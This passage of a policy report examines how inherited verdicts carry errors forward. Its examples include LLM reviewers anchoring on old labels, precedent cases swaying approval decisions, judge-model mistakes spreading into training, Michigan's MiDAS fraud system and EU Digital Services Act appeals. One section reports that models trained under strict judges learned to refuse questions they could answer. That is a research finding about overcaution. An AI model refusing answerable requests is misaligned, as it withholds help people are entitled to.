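Hiding the old label solves only part of the problem. Even when GPT-4.1 wasn't shown the label, it made exactly the same mistake as the older model on 146 of the 222 samples the older model had mislabeled. Across all 441 samples, it agreed with 167 correct labels and 146 wrong ones. Its agreement therefore raised the chance that an old label was correct from 50% to only 53%.

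The two models may tend to make the same mistakes, or some samples may be so ambiguous that models and people interpret the rules differently. In either case, the second model's agreement was very weak evidence here that the first model was right, even though the second hadn't seen the first's answer.

### Telling the model to ignore the verdict

A company could simply tell the model to ignore the earlier verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, and also tried asking it to reason step by step before answering. On the compliance samples, the results were:

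| Extra instruction | Old errors corrected, label hidden | Old errors corrected, label shown | Correct judgments switched to the planted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Ignore earlier verdicts | 29.7% | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Reason step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 13.4% |

The warning worked fairly well. On the samples with planted labels, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the label. Step-by-step reasoning helped it correct more of the older model's errors, but the wrong label still prevented many corrections. The reasoning also made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the samples the older model had got right, even when it saw no label.

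Neither the warning nor the instruction to reason step by step helped on the one summary the researchers used to test numerical scores. The earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's new score by 0.43 points with no extra instruction, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. These results come from one model and two tasks, so a company would have to test a warning on its own cases before relying on it. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is safer when the reviewer doesn't need it.

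### Past decisions on similar cases

A prompt can also contain verdicts on other cases. Xiaohongshu uses the labels of similar posts as votes on how to label a new one. A company could instead show similar cases and their verdicts to a language model and leave the weighting to the model.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, using requests for refunds, warranty repairs and insurance payments. The model saw a written policy, a new request and three past cases. The instructions told it to apply the policy, whereas GPT-6 Astra's instructions in the courier-theft task recommended the old decisions as a guide. The researchers then changed either the facts of the past cases or the decisions recorded for them.

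In one example, a customer asked the online game store Steam to refund a game they had bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. An update had removed the online mode the store had advertised. As the researchers paraphrase the policy, Steam guarantees a refund within 14 days if the customer has played for less than two hours, and reviews other requests individually.

The three past cases involved the same complaint as the new request but had weaker claims to a refund. One customer, for example, had played for 120 hours. All three were recorded as "deny", and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash denied the new request in six out of six tries. When the researchers changed the three recorded decisions to "approve" and changed nothing else, DeepSeek approved the request all six times. In one explanation, it cited "similar past cases".

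The main experiment used 65 requests under nine public policies. The researchers chose close calls, which DeepSeek had sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases. DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| Not shown | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

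Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by an average of 42 percentage points, and by 33 points for another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On policies the researchers had invented, the increase was 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 each for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In a separate run, letting DeepSeek think before answering reduced the effect from 55 to 38 points, but thinking also made it approve fewer requests in general, which may explain part of the reduction.

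These past cases were near-copies of the new request, with a few details changed. When the researchers instead used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 43 points to 9, and the true effect could have been close to zero. The effect was also small, about 4 points, for requests that weren't close calls, although those requests also came with near-copies of a different request.

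A wrong stored decision is therefore most dangerous when the search finds a very similar case and the new request is hard to decide. Unfortunately, a good search tool is designed to find very similar cases, and a company would most want guidance on hard requests.

### Facts that push the other way

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek was given the facts but not the decisions, it approved 33% of requests shown with past cases that deserved approval and 59% of requests shown with past cases that deserved denial. For Luna, the difference was 21 percentage points in the same direction.

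Yao and colleagues suggest that the models compare the new request with the old ones. Three hours of play may look like a lot when three earlier customers each played for less than two. This comparison could be a sensible way to notice what a request lacks, or strong past cases might just raise the standard the model applies to the new one.

To test whether the facts were moving DeepSeek towards the right answer, three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone. They reached a clear decision on 39. Past cases that deserved approval lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 25 points for requests the people would have approved and by 23 points for requests they would have denied. In the first group, this moved DeepSeek away from the human answer, so the effect was not just a correction.

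Even accurate records may cause harm. DeepSeek approved 55% of the requests when it saw no past cases, 44% when it saw correctly recorded approvals, and 29% when it saw correctly recorded denials. A company that filled its store of past cases with accurate approvals could therefore approve fewer borderline requests.

### Re-deciding stored cases

Another way to deal with wrong records is to have a model decide each retrieved case again, using only its facts. The company then shows the new decision in place of the stored one. The researchers tested this on a store of 468 cases under invented policies, after reversing up to half of the recorded decisions. Either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku made the new decisions. In some versions the model re-decided each of the three retrieved cases separately. In others it went through all three quickly, then separately checked only those it was unsure about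 or that matched the new request most closely.

The researchers had planned to reduce the influence of wrong decisions by at least 70% when a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong. They achieved an estimated 31% to 50%, and the results were too uncertain to rule out no reduction. But their planned measure also counted the influence of new mistakes, which the model that re-decided the cases could make even when the stored decision was correct.

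In a further analysis, they measured how far DeepSeek's decisions moved in the direction of the reversed records, again with a quarter of the store wrong:

| What DeepSeek saw | Random records reversed | Most easily retrieved records reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18 points | 40 points |
| Re-decided cases | −2 to 6 points | 5 to 10 points |
| Facts without decisions | 3 points | 17 points |

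By this measure, re-deciding removed most of the damage. When the errors were random, though, hiding the decisions was about as effective and took less work. Re-deciding was clearly better only when the errors were in the cases that the search found most easily.

The test probably makes re-deciding look better than it would be in practice. DeepSeek had helped to confirm many of the stored decisions, so it was likely to reproduce them. The researchers also chose which decisions to reverse regardless of how difficult the cases were, but real mistakes are often in cases that are easy to misjudge. In the compliance data, GPT-4.1 repeated 146 of the older model's 222 mistakes without seeing the older model's answers. A similar model re-deciding those cases would leave most of the wrong labels in place.

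### Long runs of yes or no

To save money, a company may put many cases through a single conversation, in which the model can see its own earlier answers. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals. Each test question came after 5 to 50 correctly answered questions about other items. In some conversations 90% of these earlier answers were "yes", and in others 90% were "no".

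Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points towards "no". Relative to the normal variation, the shift was more than twice as large on the questions where a model's answers had varied most from the start. Fifty earlier answers had no more effect than five.

However, the direction of the shift is doubtful. Taken literally, Temkit's formula means that conversations full of "no" made the models less likely to say "no". In a follow-up test on computer code, two models also became more likely to say "yes" after both kinds of conversation.

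A different measure, which avoids this problem, is how often a model's most common answer changed after it saw a run of earlier answers. This happened in 15% of comparisons, and in 11% for forum comments. Some of these answers would have changed by chance, since the models weren't perfectly consistent to begin with.

Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each important case. If that is too expensive, a company can start one only for the cases the model is unsure about, and mix likely approvals with likely rejections in the rest.

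### When past cases improve decisions

Past cases can also make a model much more accurate. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, which pick an answer from a list instead of writing text. The models had to choose the exact rule a post broke, or answer that it broke none. They always saw the full list of rules, and in one version also saw the five most similar past posts with the decisions on them.

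| Correct choices | Jev, rules only | Jev, with past cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, with past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider set of Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech rules | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev improved in every test. Laya improved on the Facebook rules but was still wrong most of the time, and it got slightly worse in the large Reddit communities. On a separate set of tweets, the past cases lowered Laya's AUC, a measure of how well its scores separate offensive posts from the rest, from 0.80 to 0.70.

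Past cases should help, because written rules rarely settle every question. A community's ban on "low-effort posts" means little until someone has seen which posts its moderators remove. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang in which past cases were a better guide to the correct decision than general rules in most of the communities studied.

But Jev may have improved by finding similar posts and copying their labels, including any mistakes, rather than by understanding the rules better. On the Facebook test, it did just as well (52.5%) when it saw no written rules and the past cases had arbitrary codes in place of the rules' names. The past cases and the correct answers also came from the same datasets, so copied mistakes could count as correct, as in the courier-theft task. Mazzoni and Failla warn that using past cases can reproduce old inconsistency and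 bias.

Yao and colleagues avoided this problem in a small experiment by using 24 requests whose answers a computer could calculate, such as whether a customer had returned something within 14 days. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with correctly recorded ones and 81.2% with wrongly recorded ones. This suggests correct past cases help and wrong ones do little harm when the rules give a definite answer. With so few requests, however, the difference between correct and wrong records could be due to chance.

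### Labels from one model in the training of another

Developers often use one AI model to filter, score or train another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises most developers for either treating a judge model's answers as ground truth or applying rough corrections when they evaluate language models.

Suppose a company uses a model to flag unsafe actions by its AI agents. A second model reviews the flagged actions, and the flags it confirms become training labels for the next version of the first model, so even a wrong label will appear to have the support of two models. If 1,000 flags are wrong and the second model corrects mistakes as often as GPT-4.1 did on the compliance samples, 784 wrong labels will enter the training data when it can't see the original flags, and 887 will when it can.

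Human review may miss such mistakes. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a moderation model trained mostly on labels from a tool based on GPT-4. They wrote two versions of each policy, with the same meaning in different words, and had the tool label posts under both. People reviewed only the posts where the two labels differed. This was a good way to find unclear wording and saved a great deal of work, but it couldn't reveal mistakes that the tool made under both versions. If the tool mislabelled 400 posts under both versions and another 200 under only one, reviewers would see only the 200.

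Researchers have measured how errors pass from one model to another, though not in moderation. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had language models mark the names of people, places, chemicals and other things in text, then trained smaller models on those labels. On four datasets, the smaller model scored within about three points of the model that produced its labels. Training on correct labels instead raised the smaller model's score by 9 to 17 points. This improvement shows that wrong labels had lowered its score, though the two models' similar scores don't prove that they made the same mistakes.

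*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. In its simplified model, the labelling model learns from imperfect data. It gives the right answer if, for each category *c*, the share of cases with the correct label is larger than the share with any particular wrong label *c′* by a fixed margin:

*R*(*c*, *c*) > *R*(*c*, *c′*) + margin

A second model that learns only from the first model's top answer for each case needs the same condition. If the first model gives the second its two best answers for each case, the second can be right without the extra margin, because the correct label only has to be more common than each wrong one.

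### How eleven rejections became a rule

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether it matters which mistakes a judge makes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. An answer earned one point if the judge accepted it and zero if not, while "I don't know" earned half a point. Answering therefore scored higher on average only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

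Isolated mistakes mostly did not spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own trained model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

Mistakes about a whole category spread much further. Among the 750 training questions were 17 about the capitals of states that no longer exist. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other capitals of former states that it could name before, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it still got 94% of the refused capitals right.

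To test the cause, the researchers copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers. On new questions, Llama refused 31% of the capitals when all 12 were accepted, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all 12 were rejected. When the researchers repeated the test with a more lenient set of verdicts, refusals rose from 5% with all 12 accepted to 90% with all 12 rejected.

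The damage was hard to see in the usual statistics because models trained by strict judges refused about as many questions they could have answered as models trained with equally strict random rejections. However, the refusals under strict judges were concentrated in particular categories. Having five judges vote did not help. The judges tended to reject the same answers, so the majority still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12, and the trained models refused at least 85% of the capitals they had known.

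If moderation models learn in the same way, a judge that wrongly rejects a dozen history lessons about propaganda could do more harm than one that makes a dozen unrelated mistakes. This is still uncertain. Yue and Vance ran one experiment on refusing requests, but it couldn't answer the question because the judges' rejections didn't fall into clear categories. Their main results also come from fairly small models and short factual answers.

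They recommend checking a judge before training by giving it answers that are probably correct and counting its rejections by category. After training, developers should count the new model's refusals in the same way. This works only with the right categories. A developer who sorted the trivia questions into "history" and "geography" could easily miss that the model had stopped naming the capitals of former states.

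## Appeals that can correct an inherited error

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, often because they hadn't answered a questionnaire. Appeals settled only about 7% of these cases. When the state rechecked the rest, it reversed 70%. An appeal is the usual way to correct an inherited error, but it works only for people who know there is something to challenge. It may also correct one case while leaving the same mistake everywhere else.

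### How silence became fraud in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had written, and was not a learning model. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what people had told the agency when they claimed benefits. If the two didn't match, it sent the person a questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived, MiDAS recorded that the person had deliberately misled the agency. The questionnaire didn't warn people that ignoring it would lead to a fraud finding. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent, and some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the person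 also indicated that any mistake was unintentional.

The agency itself created many of the mismatches. Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. For example, a woman might earn $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other seven. Her employer would report $6,000. Spread over the quarter, that is about $460 a week, so she would seem to have worked in every week she claimed benefits.

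After a fraud finding, the agency demanded repayment of the overpaid benefits, plus interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. The person had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. None of these steps required anyone to re-examine the finding.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The following May, after a former employer had said she left voluntarily, an examiner opened a fraud case and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She had no current claim and sometimes deleted the agency's emails unread. She didn't reply, and a year later the agency found on that basis that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

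### What the state found when it checked

The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. Two years later, it finished rechecking every fraud finding from the MiDAS period that nobody had appealed. The results come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases never appealed | Share reversed |
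|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both | 62,784 | 70% |

The figure most often quoted for MiDAS, 93%, is too high for the period as a whole. It comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases, according to FOX 17 (2016).

A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. They might still have to repay the benefits, though not the penalty. In other cases, the supposed overpayment depended on averaged wages. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of them.

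The lower reversal rate in cases that went to an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, although those cases may have been stronger to begin with. Human involvement still didn't help enough. Staff who made fraud findings themselves used the same logic trees as the computer, so they could repeat its mistakes without looking at its answer.

### How the lawsuits ended

In early 2017, Michigan settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection under the automated system and to review the fraud findings, including those against people who had never complained. The state later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

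A separate case in the state courts concerned compensation. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The dissenting judges objected, among other things, that creating such a remedy was the legislature's job. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

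Cahoo's own federal case failed. When it returned to the appeals court, it covered only a few people who had been offered some procedural protection before losing any benefits. Chief Judge Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, ruled for two agency supervisors because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that these procedures violated clearly established law. The ruling concerned the supervisors' liability and did not find that MiDAS had been accurate.

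### Why restoring one case is not enough

Michigan eventually looked for mistakes in cases that nobody had appealed, but most appeal systems don't. A bad entry in a media bank might wrongly remove 1,000 copies of an image. If 20% of the users appeal and 98% of them win, the platform restores 196 posts and leaves the other 804 down.

Better reviewers would barely change this, because 800 of the 1,000 posts would stay down even if every appeal succeeded. Doubling the share of users who appeal would help more, but 608 posts would still stay down. Restoring all 1,000 requires a reversal that applies to every copy.

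Restoring every copy is risky because some users may have added captions that do break the rules. The platform should stop treating the bank match as a reason for removal, then run its ordinary checks on each post before restoring it. This takes much less work than waiting for 1,000 appeals and handling each one.

The same reasoning applies to a bad rule. Once Michigan knew that averaging wages produced false accusations, it could look for every case that relied on averages instead of waiting for each person to explain at a hearing that they had lost their job mid-quarter.

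### Who appeals

The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. It may differ from the system's error rate because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

Imagine a platform that removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and whose appeal reviewers never make a mistake. Its error rate is 10%, but its overturn rate could be almost anything:

| Who appeals | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
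|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of wronged users, 2% of rule-breakers | 380 | 200 | 53% |
| 20% of both | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| 5% of wronged users, 20% of rule-breakers | 1,850 | 50 | 3% |

The last row is plausible because professional spammers have good reason to appeal everything, while an innocent person may not know that a decision exists. Real reviewers also make mistakes. If they upheld half of the wrongful removals in the first row, the overturn rate would fall from 53% to 26%, so worse reviewing would make the platform look better.

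Such measures varied widely in Michigan. Judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a report on the state Auditor General's findings. The other 92% included cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back, so they weren't all clear wins for the accused. The agency reversed 70% of the fraud findings that nobody appealed. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions, including those in ordinary disputes about benefits.

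The 70% figure is the most useful for judging MiDAS because it covers nearly all the findings. It also shows how wrong it would have been to treat an unappealed finding as confirmed. A model trained on those 62,784 cases, all labeled "fraud", would have learned from about 44,000 labels that the agency later withdrew.

Skeadas and colleagues recommend that platforms publish AI errors and reversal rates. The reversal rates would be much more informative if platforms also audited a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. In Michigan, a random sample of 50 of the 62,784 findings would have contained about 35 bad ones, enough to show that something was badly wrong without rechecking them all.

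### What the reviewer sees first

Hiding the earlier verdict until the reviewer has judged the case can make an appeal more independent. In the compliance experiment, GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many old mistakes when it could see the old label. Human reviewers may react differently, but the risk of anchoring makes it worth trying to hide the verdict from them too.

Hiding the earlier verdict from the reviewer doesn't help if the rule itself is wrong. A Michigan examiner who couldn't see the computer's finding would still have treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The reviewer therefore needs permission to question the rule, or at least to report that it gives absurd results.

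It also shouldn't be easier for an examiner to agree with the computer than to disagree. CSG, a consulting firm that advised Michigan, recommended that an examiner review each decision the computer proposed. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed, so a busy examiner could have agreed just to avoid the extra step.

However, there is a good case for showing reviewers the history. "See you outside your house tonight" could be a friendly message, or a threat from someone the platform has already penalised for stalking the recipient. A tenth unusual refund claim in a month is much harder to explain innocently than a single one. If reviewers can't see earlier cases, people who break the rules repeatedly can present each violation as their first.

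A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to record a judgment on the new case before opening the history, then explain any change of mind. The history should include the earlier posts or claims, not just a list of strikes. This takes longer, so a platform might reserve it for permanent bans and other severe penalties, plus a random sample of the remaining cases.

### Power over the source record

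A reviewer who can restore a post but can't correct the bank entry that flagged it will see the same mistake again. In Michigan, split responsibility hurt Grant Bauserman. In December 2014, the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, and the agency passed the case to the office that held hearings, which sent it back. In June 2015, with his protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. It didn't declare its finding "null and void" until September, after reviewing the information he had submitted.

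Credit disputes have a related weakness when the bureau only asks the lender to check its own record. Whoever hears an appeal should be able to correct the source record, or order its owner to correct it and then confirm that the owner did.

However, a mistaken reversal would spread as quickly as a mistaken flag. If a reviewer wrongly clears a banked image of sexual abuse, copies could reappear across the platform. It is safer to let one reviewer pause the automatic action and require a second, independent reviewer to delete the entry. For the most harmful material, the platform could keep blocking matches while the second reviewer decides.

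Repeated reversals should also trigger a review automatically. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) reported that by September 2015, Michigan's staff had rechecked 7,328 cases pulled back from the hearing office and upheld only 8%. That was ample reason to recheck the rest. But the agency didn't announce a review of the remaining cases in which staff had been involved until January 2017, after a congressman pressed for one, and finished it that August.

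An automatic trigger needs somebody responsible for acting on it. Meta's alert about the Colombian cartoon went off, but the software kept deleting copies. If the threshold is too low, staff will spend their time rechecking correct entries, and organised groups may file appeals in bulk to force a review. Counting only successful appeals makes this manipulation much harder.

### Tracing what relied on the verdict

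Correcting the original finding doesn't undo decisions that already relied on it. A fraud finding in Michigan could lead to a lost tax refund, a debt on a credit report or a criminal charge, and each had to be corrected separately. The state dropped charges against 186 people in July 2017 (WKAR, 2017). In February 2019, it was still asking the public to help find about 500 people who were owed refunds (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). Carr reported in 2024 that some of the accused were still failing credit checks.

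Sometimes a correction didn't reach the accused person for the same reason that the accusation hadn't. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires and fraud notices to an address she had left. In October 2016, it mailed her a new decision, and the letter came back as undeliverable. By then the agency had taken $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk had reported the wrong wages, by mistake according to her, and later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency, so hers is not a clear case of wrongful accusation. She was still entitled to know what the agency had decided.

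To trace the effects of a verdict, an institution has to record which later decisions used it. A platform can then recalculate every penalty that followed a mistaken strike as if the strike had never existed. An institution that shared a mistaken fraud marker has to notify each firm that received it and ask what that firm did next. If the mistake is in a training label, retraining a large model right away is expensive, so the institution could correct the label now, include it in the next scheduled training, and have people review similar cases until then.

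These records cost money and also carry a privacy risk, since a log of everyone who received a false accusation preserves the accusation.

### Penalties, deadlines and silence

Suspending a penalty during an appeal prevents some of the harm that is hardest to reverse. Michigan now delays collection while an appeal is pending, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) explains. Under that rule, Bauserman would have kept his refund, and the state could still have collected the money later if he had lost.

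A ban for threatening someone is different, because delaying it gives the person more time to carry out the threat. Skeadas and colleagues suggest considering temporary restrictions while a permanent ban is under review. A platform could, for example, stop a suspected scammer from sending messages but let them download their photographs. Suspending a penalty during an appeal also encourages pointless appeals, since a guilty person gains time by filing one. Deciding appeals quickly is the best protection against this.

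Deadlines should therefore apply to reviewers as well as the people who appeal. Michigan's backlog of appeals passed 26,000 cases in April 2015. A strict time limit can make matters worse if the institution doesn't hire more staff, because the fastest way to clear a queue is to uphold every decision. If a platform misses its deadline, it could lift penalties in the less dangerous cases until it decides the appeal.

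An inherited verdict may have no effect for months, so the time limit for an appeal can pass before the person knows about the verdict. Teddy Broe missed the agency's notices because it sent them to an online account he no longer used. When he wrote to appeal in April 2015, the agency first rejected his appeal as too late, then reconsidered and ruled in his favour. Michigan's notices mentioned the 30-day limit but not that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. It would be fairer to start the time limit when the person learns about the verdict, or when somebody uses it against them. Because evidence gets lost over time, an institution may reasonably set a longer outer limit, provided it also stops relying on the verdict after that date.

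Finally, an institution shouldn't treat silence as proof, as MiDAS did. Suppose 10% of wage mismatches involve fraud, and 60% of the fraudsters and 50% of the honest people don't answer the questionnaire. Silence multiplies the odds of fraud by only 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, which raises the probability from 10% to about 12%.

People shouldn't be able to block an investigation by ignoring their mail. If someone doesn't reply, the agency can try another address, call the employer and decide on the evidence it has. It may find that the person was overpaid, but it shouldn't find that they lied unless it has evidence of that beyond their failure to reply.

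### Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives social media users several of these protections. When a platform restricts a post or an account, Article 17 requires it to explain which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether it used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. The article doesn't expressly require the platform to disclose that an old strike or a match with a banked image caused the decision, although the duty to state the facts could cover this.

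Under Article 20, the user can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. The platform can't decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. These requirements apply only to the complaint, so the original removal can still be fully automatic. The article also doesn't specify how closely staff must review each complaint, so approving a machine's answer in five seconds may technically count as supervision.

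Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Users who have reported illegal content can also challenge a platform's refusal to remove it. The platform has to cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's decision. The body usually has 90 days to decide. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026.

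Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users have appealed internally since the DSA took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rates are higher at outside dispute bodies. The figures below also come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) and from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights, another dispute body.

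| Decisions by outside bodies | Period | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cases on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including default decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 88% |
| User Rights, after examining the substance | 2025 | 72% |
| User Rights, all concluded cases | 2025 | 84% |

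None of these figures is an error rate for the platforms, because few users go to an outside body, and those who do may have unusually strong cases or more patience than most. The overturn rate also depends on the type of dispute. When Appeals Centre Europe could see the content, it overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave reported content up.

Default decisions are also based on silence, but they go against the platform. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user without judging whether the platform was right. It did so 7,378 times, in 72% of its decisions. This is a fair way to treat a company that has the evidence and won't share it, but nobody should label a post as following the rules because of a default decision.

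Users whose accounts are banned have a right to an outside review, but they rarely get one in practice. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Across all platforms, Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed fewer than 150 account suspensions by March 2026, and overturned 35%. That figure may understate the share of suspensions that were wrong if platforms are quicker to send the files that support their decisions. The Centre also asks only for the last post that led to the suspension, so it can miss an earlier mistake. If an account was suspended after ten strikes, the last post may well have broken the rules even though the fourth did not.

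Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the platform will act on it either. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. In one of Appeals Centre Europe's cases, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore it and remove the strike. TikTok did both, which corrected the account's record.

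Internal complaints may be getting less effective for people who report illegal content. Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, cites figures from HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. The success rate of its complaints about platforms' refusals to act on reports fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. Platforms may have become worse at handling complaints, or they may have made fewer mistakes in their first decisions, leaving HateAid with weaker complaints. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

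### Which duties reach later copies

Most of the DSA's appeal rules protect the person affected by one decision. They don't expressly require a platform to find other people whose identical posts it removed for the same reason.

| Duty | Whom it covers | Does it reach later copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons (Article 17) | Each user whose post or account the platform restricts | Only by giving each affected user a separate explanation |
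| Hear complaints (Article 20) | The person who complains | No express duty |
| Cooperate with outside bodies (Article 21) | The parties to the dispute | No express duty |
| Publish figures on disputes (Article 24) | The public | No, but the figures may reveal a pattern |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Everyone affected by a very large platform | Possibly, if the error is serious or widespread enough |

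Appeals Centre Europe decides only the individual disputes it receives, and its decisions don't comment on general policy. This also limits what it can do about harmful material that platforms have wrongly cleared. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the organisation Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre sided with Vigilia Tech in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the posts were still online. A ruling on one comment didn't require Meta to look for the same insult elsewhere.

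The risk rules are broader but vaguer. Article 35 lists acting on outside bodies' decisions as one way for a very large platform to reduce systemic risks. A regulator could argue that a platform hasn't dealt with the risk if it keeps restoring copies of one image but leaves the mistaken entry in its image bank. But a user whose post was removed can't use Article 35 to make the platform restore everyone else's. Michigan's 2017 settlement was much more direct, because it required the state to review the findings whether or not the person had appealed.

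## Training systems to treat past verdicts as uncertain

An appeal usually begins after a wrong verdict has hurt someone. Institutions can act earlier by recording how reliable each past verdict is and training their models to take that into account. If they know how often their labels are wrong, they can correct for much of the error. They can't do this for cases nobody examined, so they also need to check some cases at random, including some that involve innocent people.

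### What to store with each label

When the platform removed the history teacher's poster, it stored the photograph with one word, "violation". A fuller entry would include the label's provenance:

| Field | Entry for the poster | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One reviewer, who could see the classifier's flag | Shows that the two judgments were not independent |
| Date | 3 March | Old evidence may no longer apply |
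| Evidence | Viewed the image, didn't open the caption | Shows a later reviewer what the first one missed |
| Rule version | Hateful organisations, version 12 | The answer may change when the rule does |
| Appeal status | Reversed on 20 March | Keeps the wrong label out of the next training run |
| Copied from | Nothing (original judgment) | Lets the platform count copies once |
| Reason for review | High classifier score | Shows that the case was not a random one |

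Suppose the software then removes 100 copies of the poster. The training data contain 101 "violation" labels that all come from one judgment. If each copy's entry names the original, the platform can keep a single example or give each entry a weight of 1/101. It should group entries by the judgment they came from, not by how similar the images look. Two reviewers who judge the same poster without seeing each other's answers have made two judgments, and both should count.

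When the teacher wins her appeal, the platform can use the same field to find the 100 copies and withdraw their labels. The new label depends on why she won. If a reviewer decided that the image itself was harmless, the new label is "no violation". But if she won by default because the platform never sent the post to an outside body, the platform should leave the label blank.

### Removing a label from a trained model

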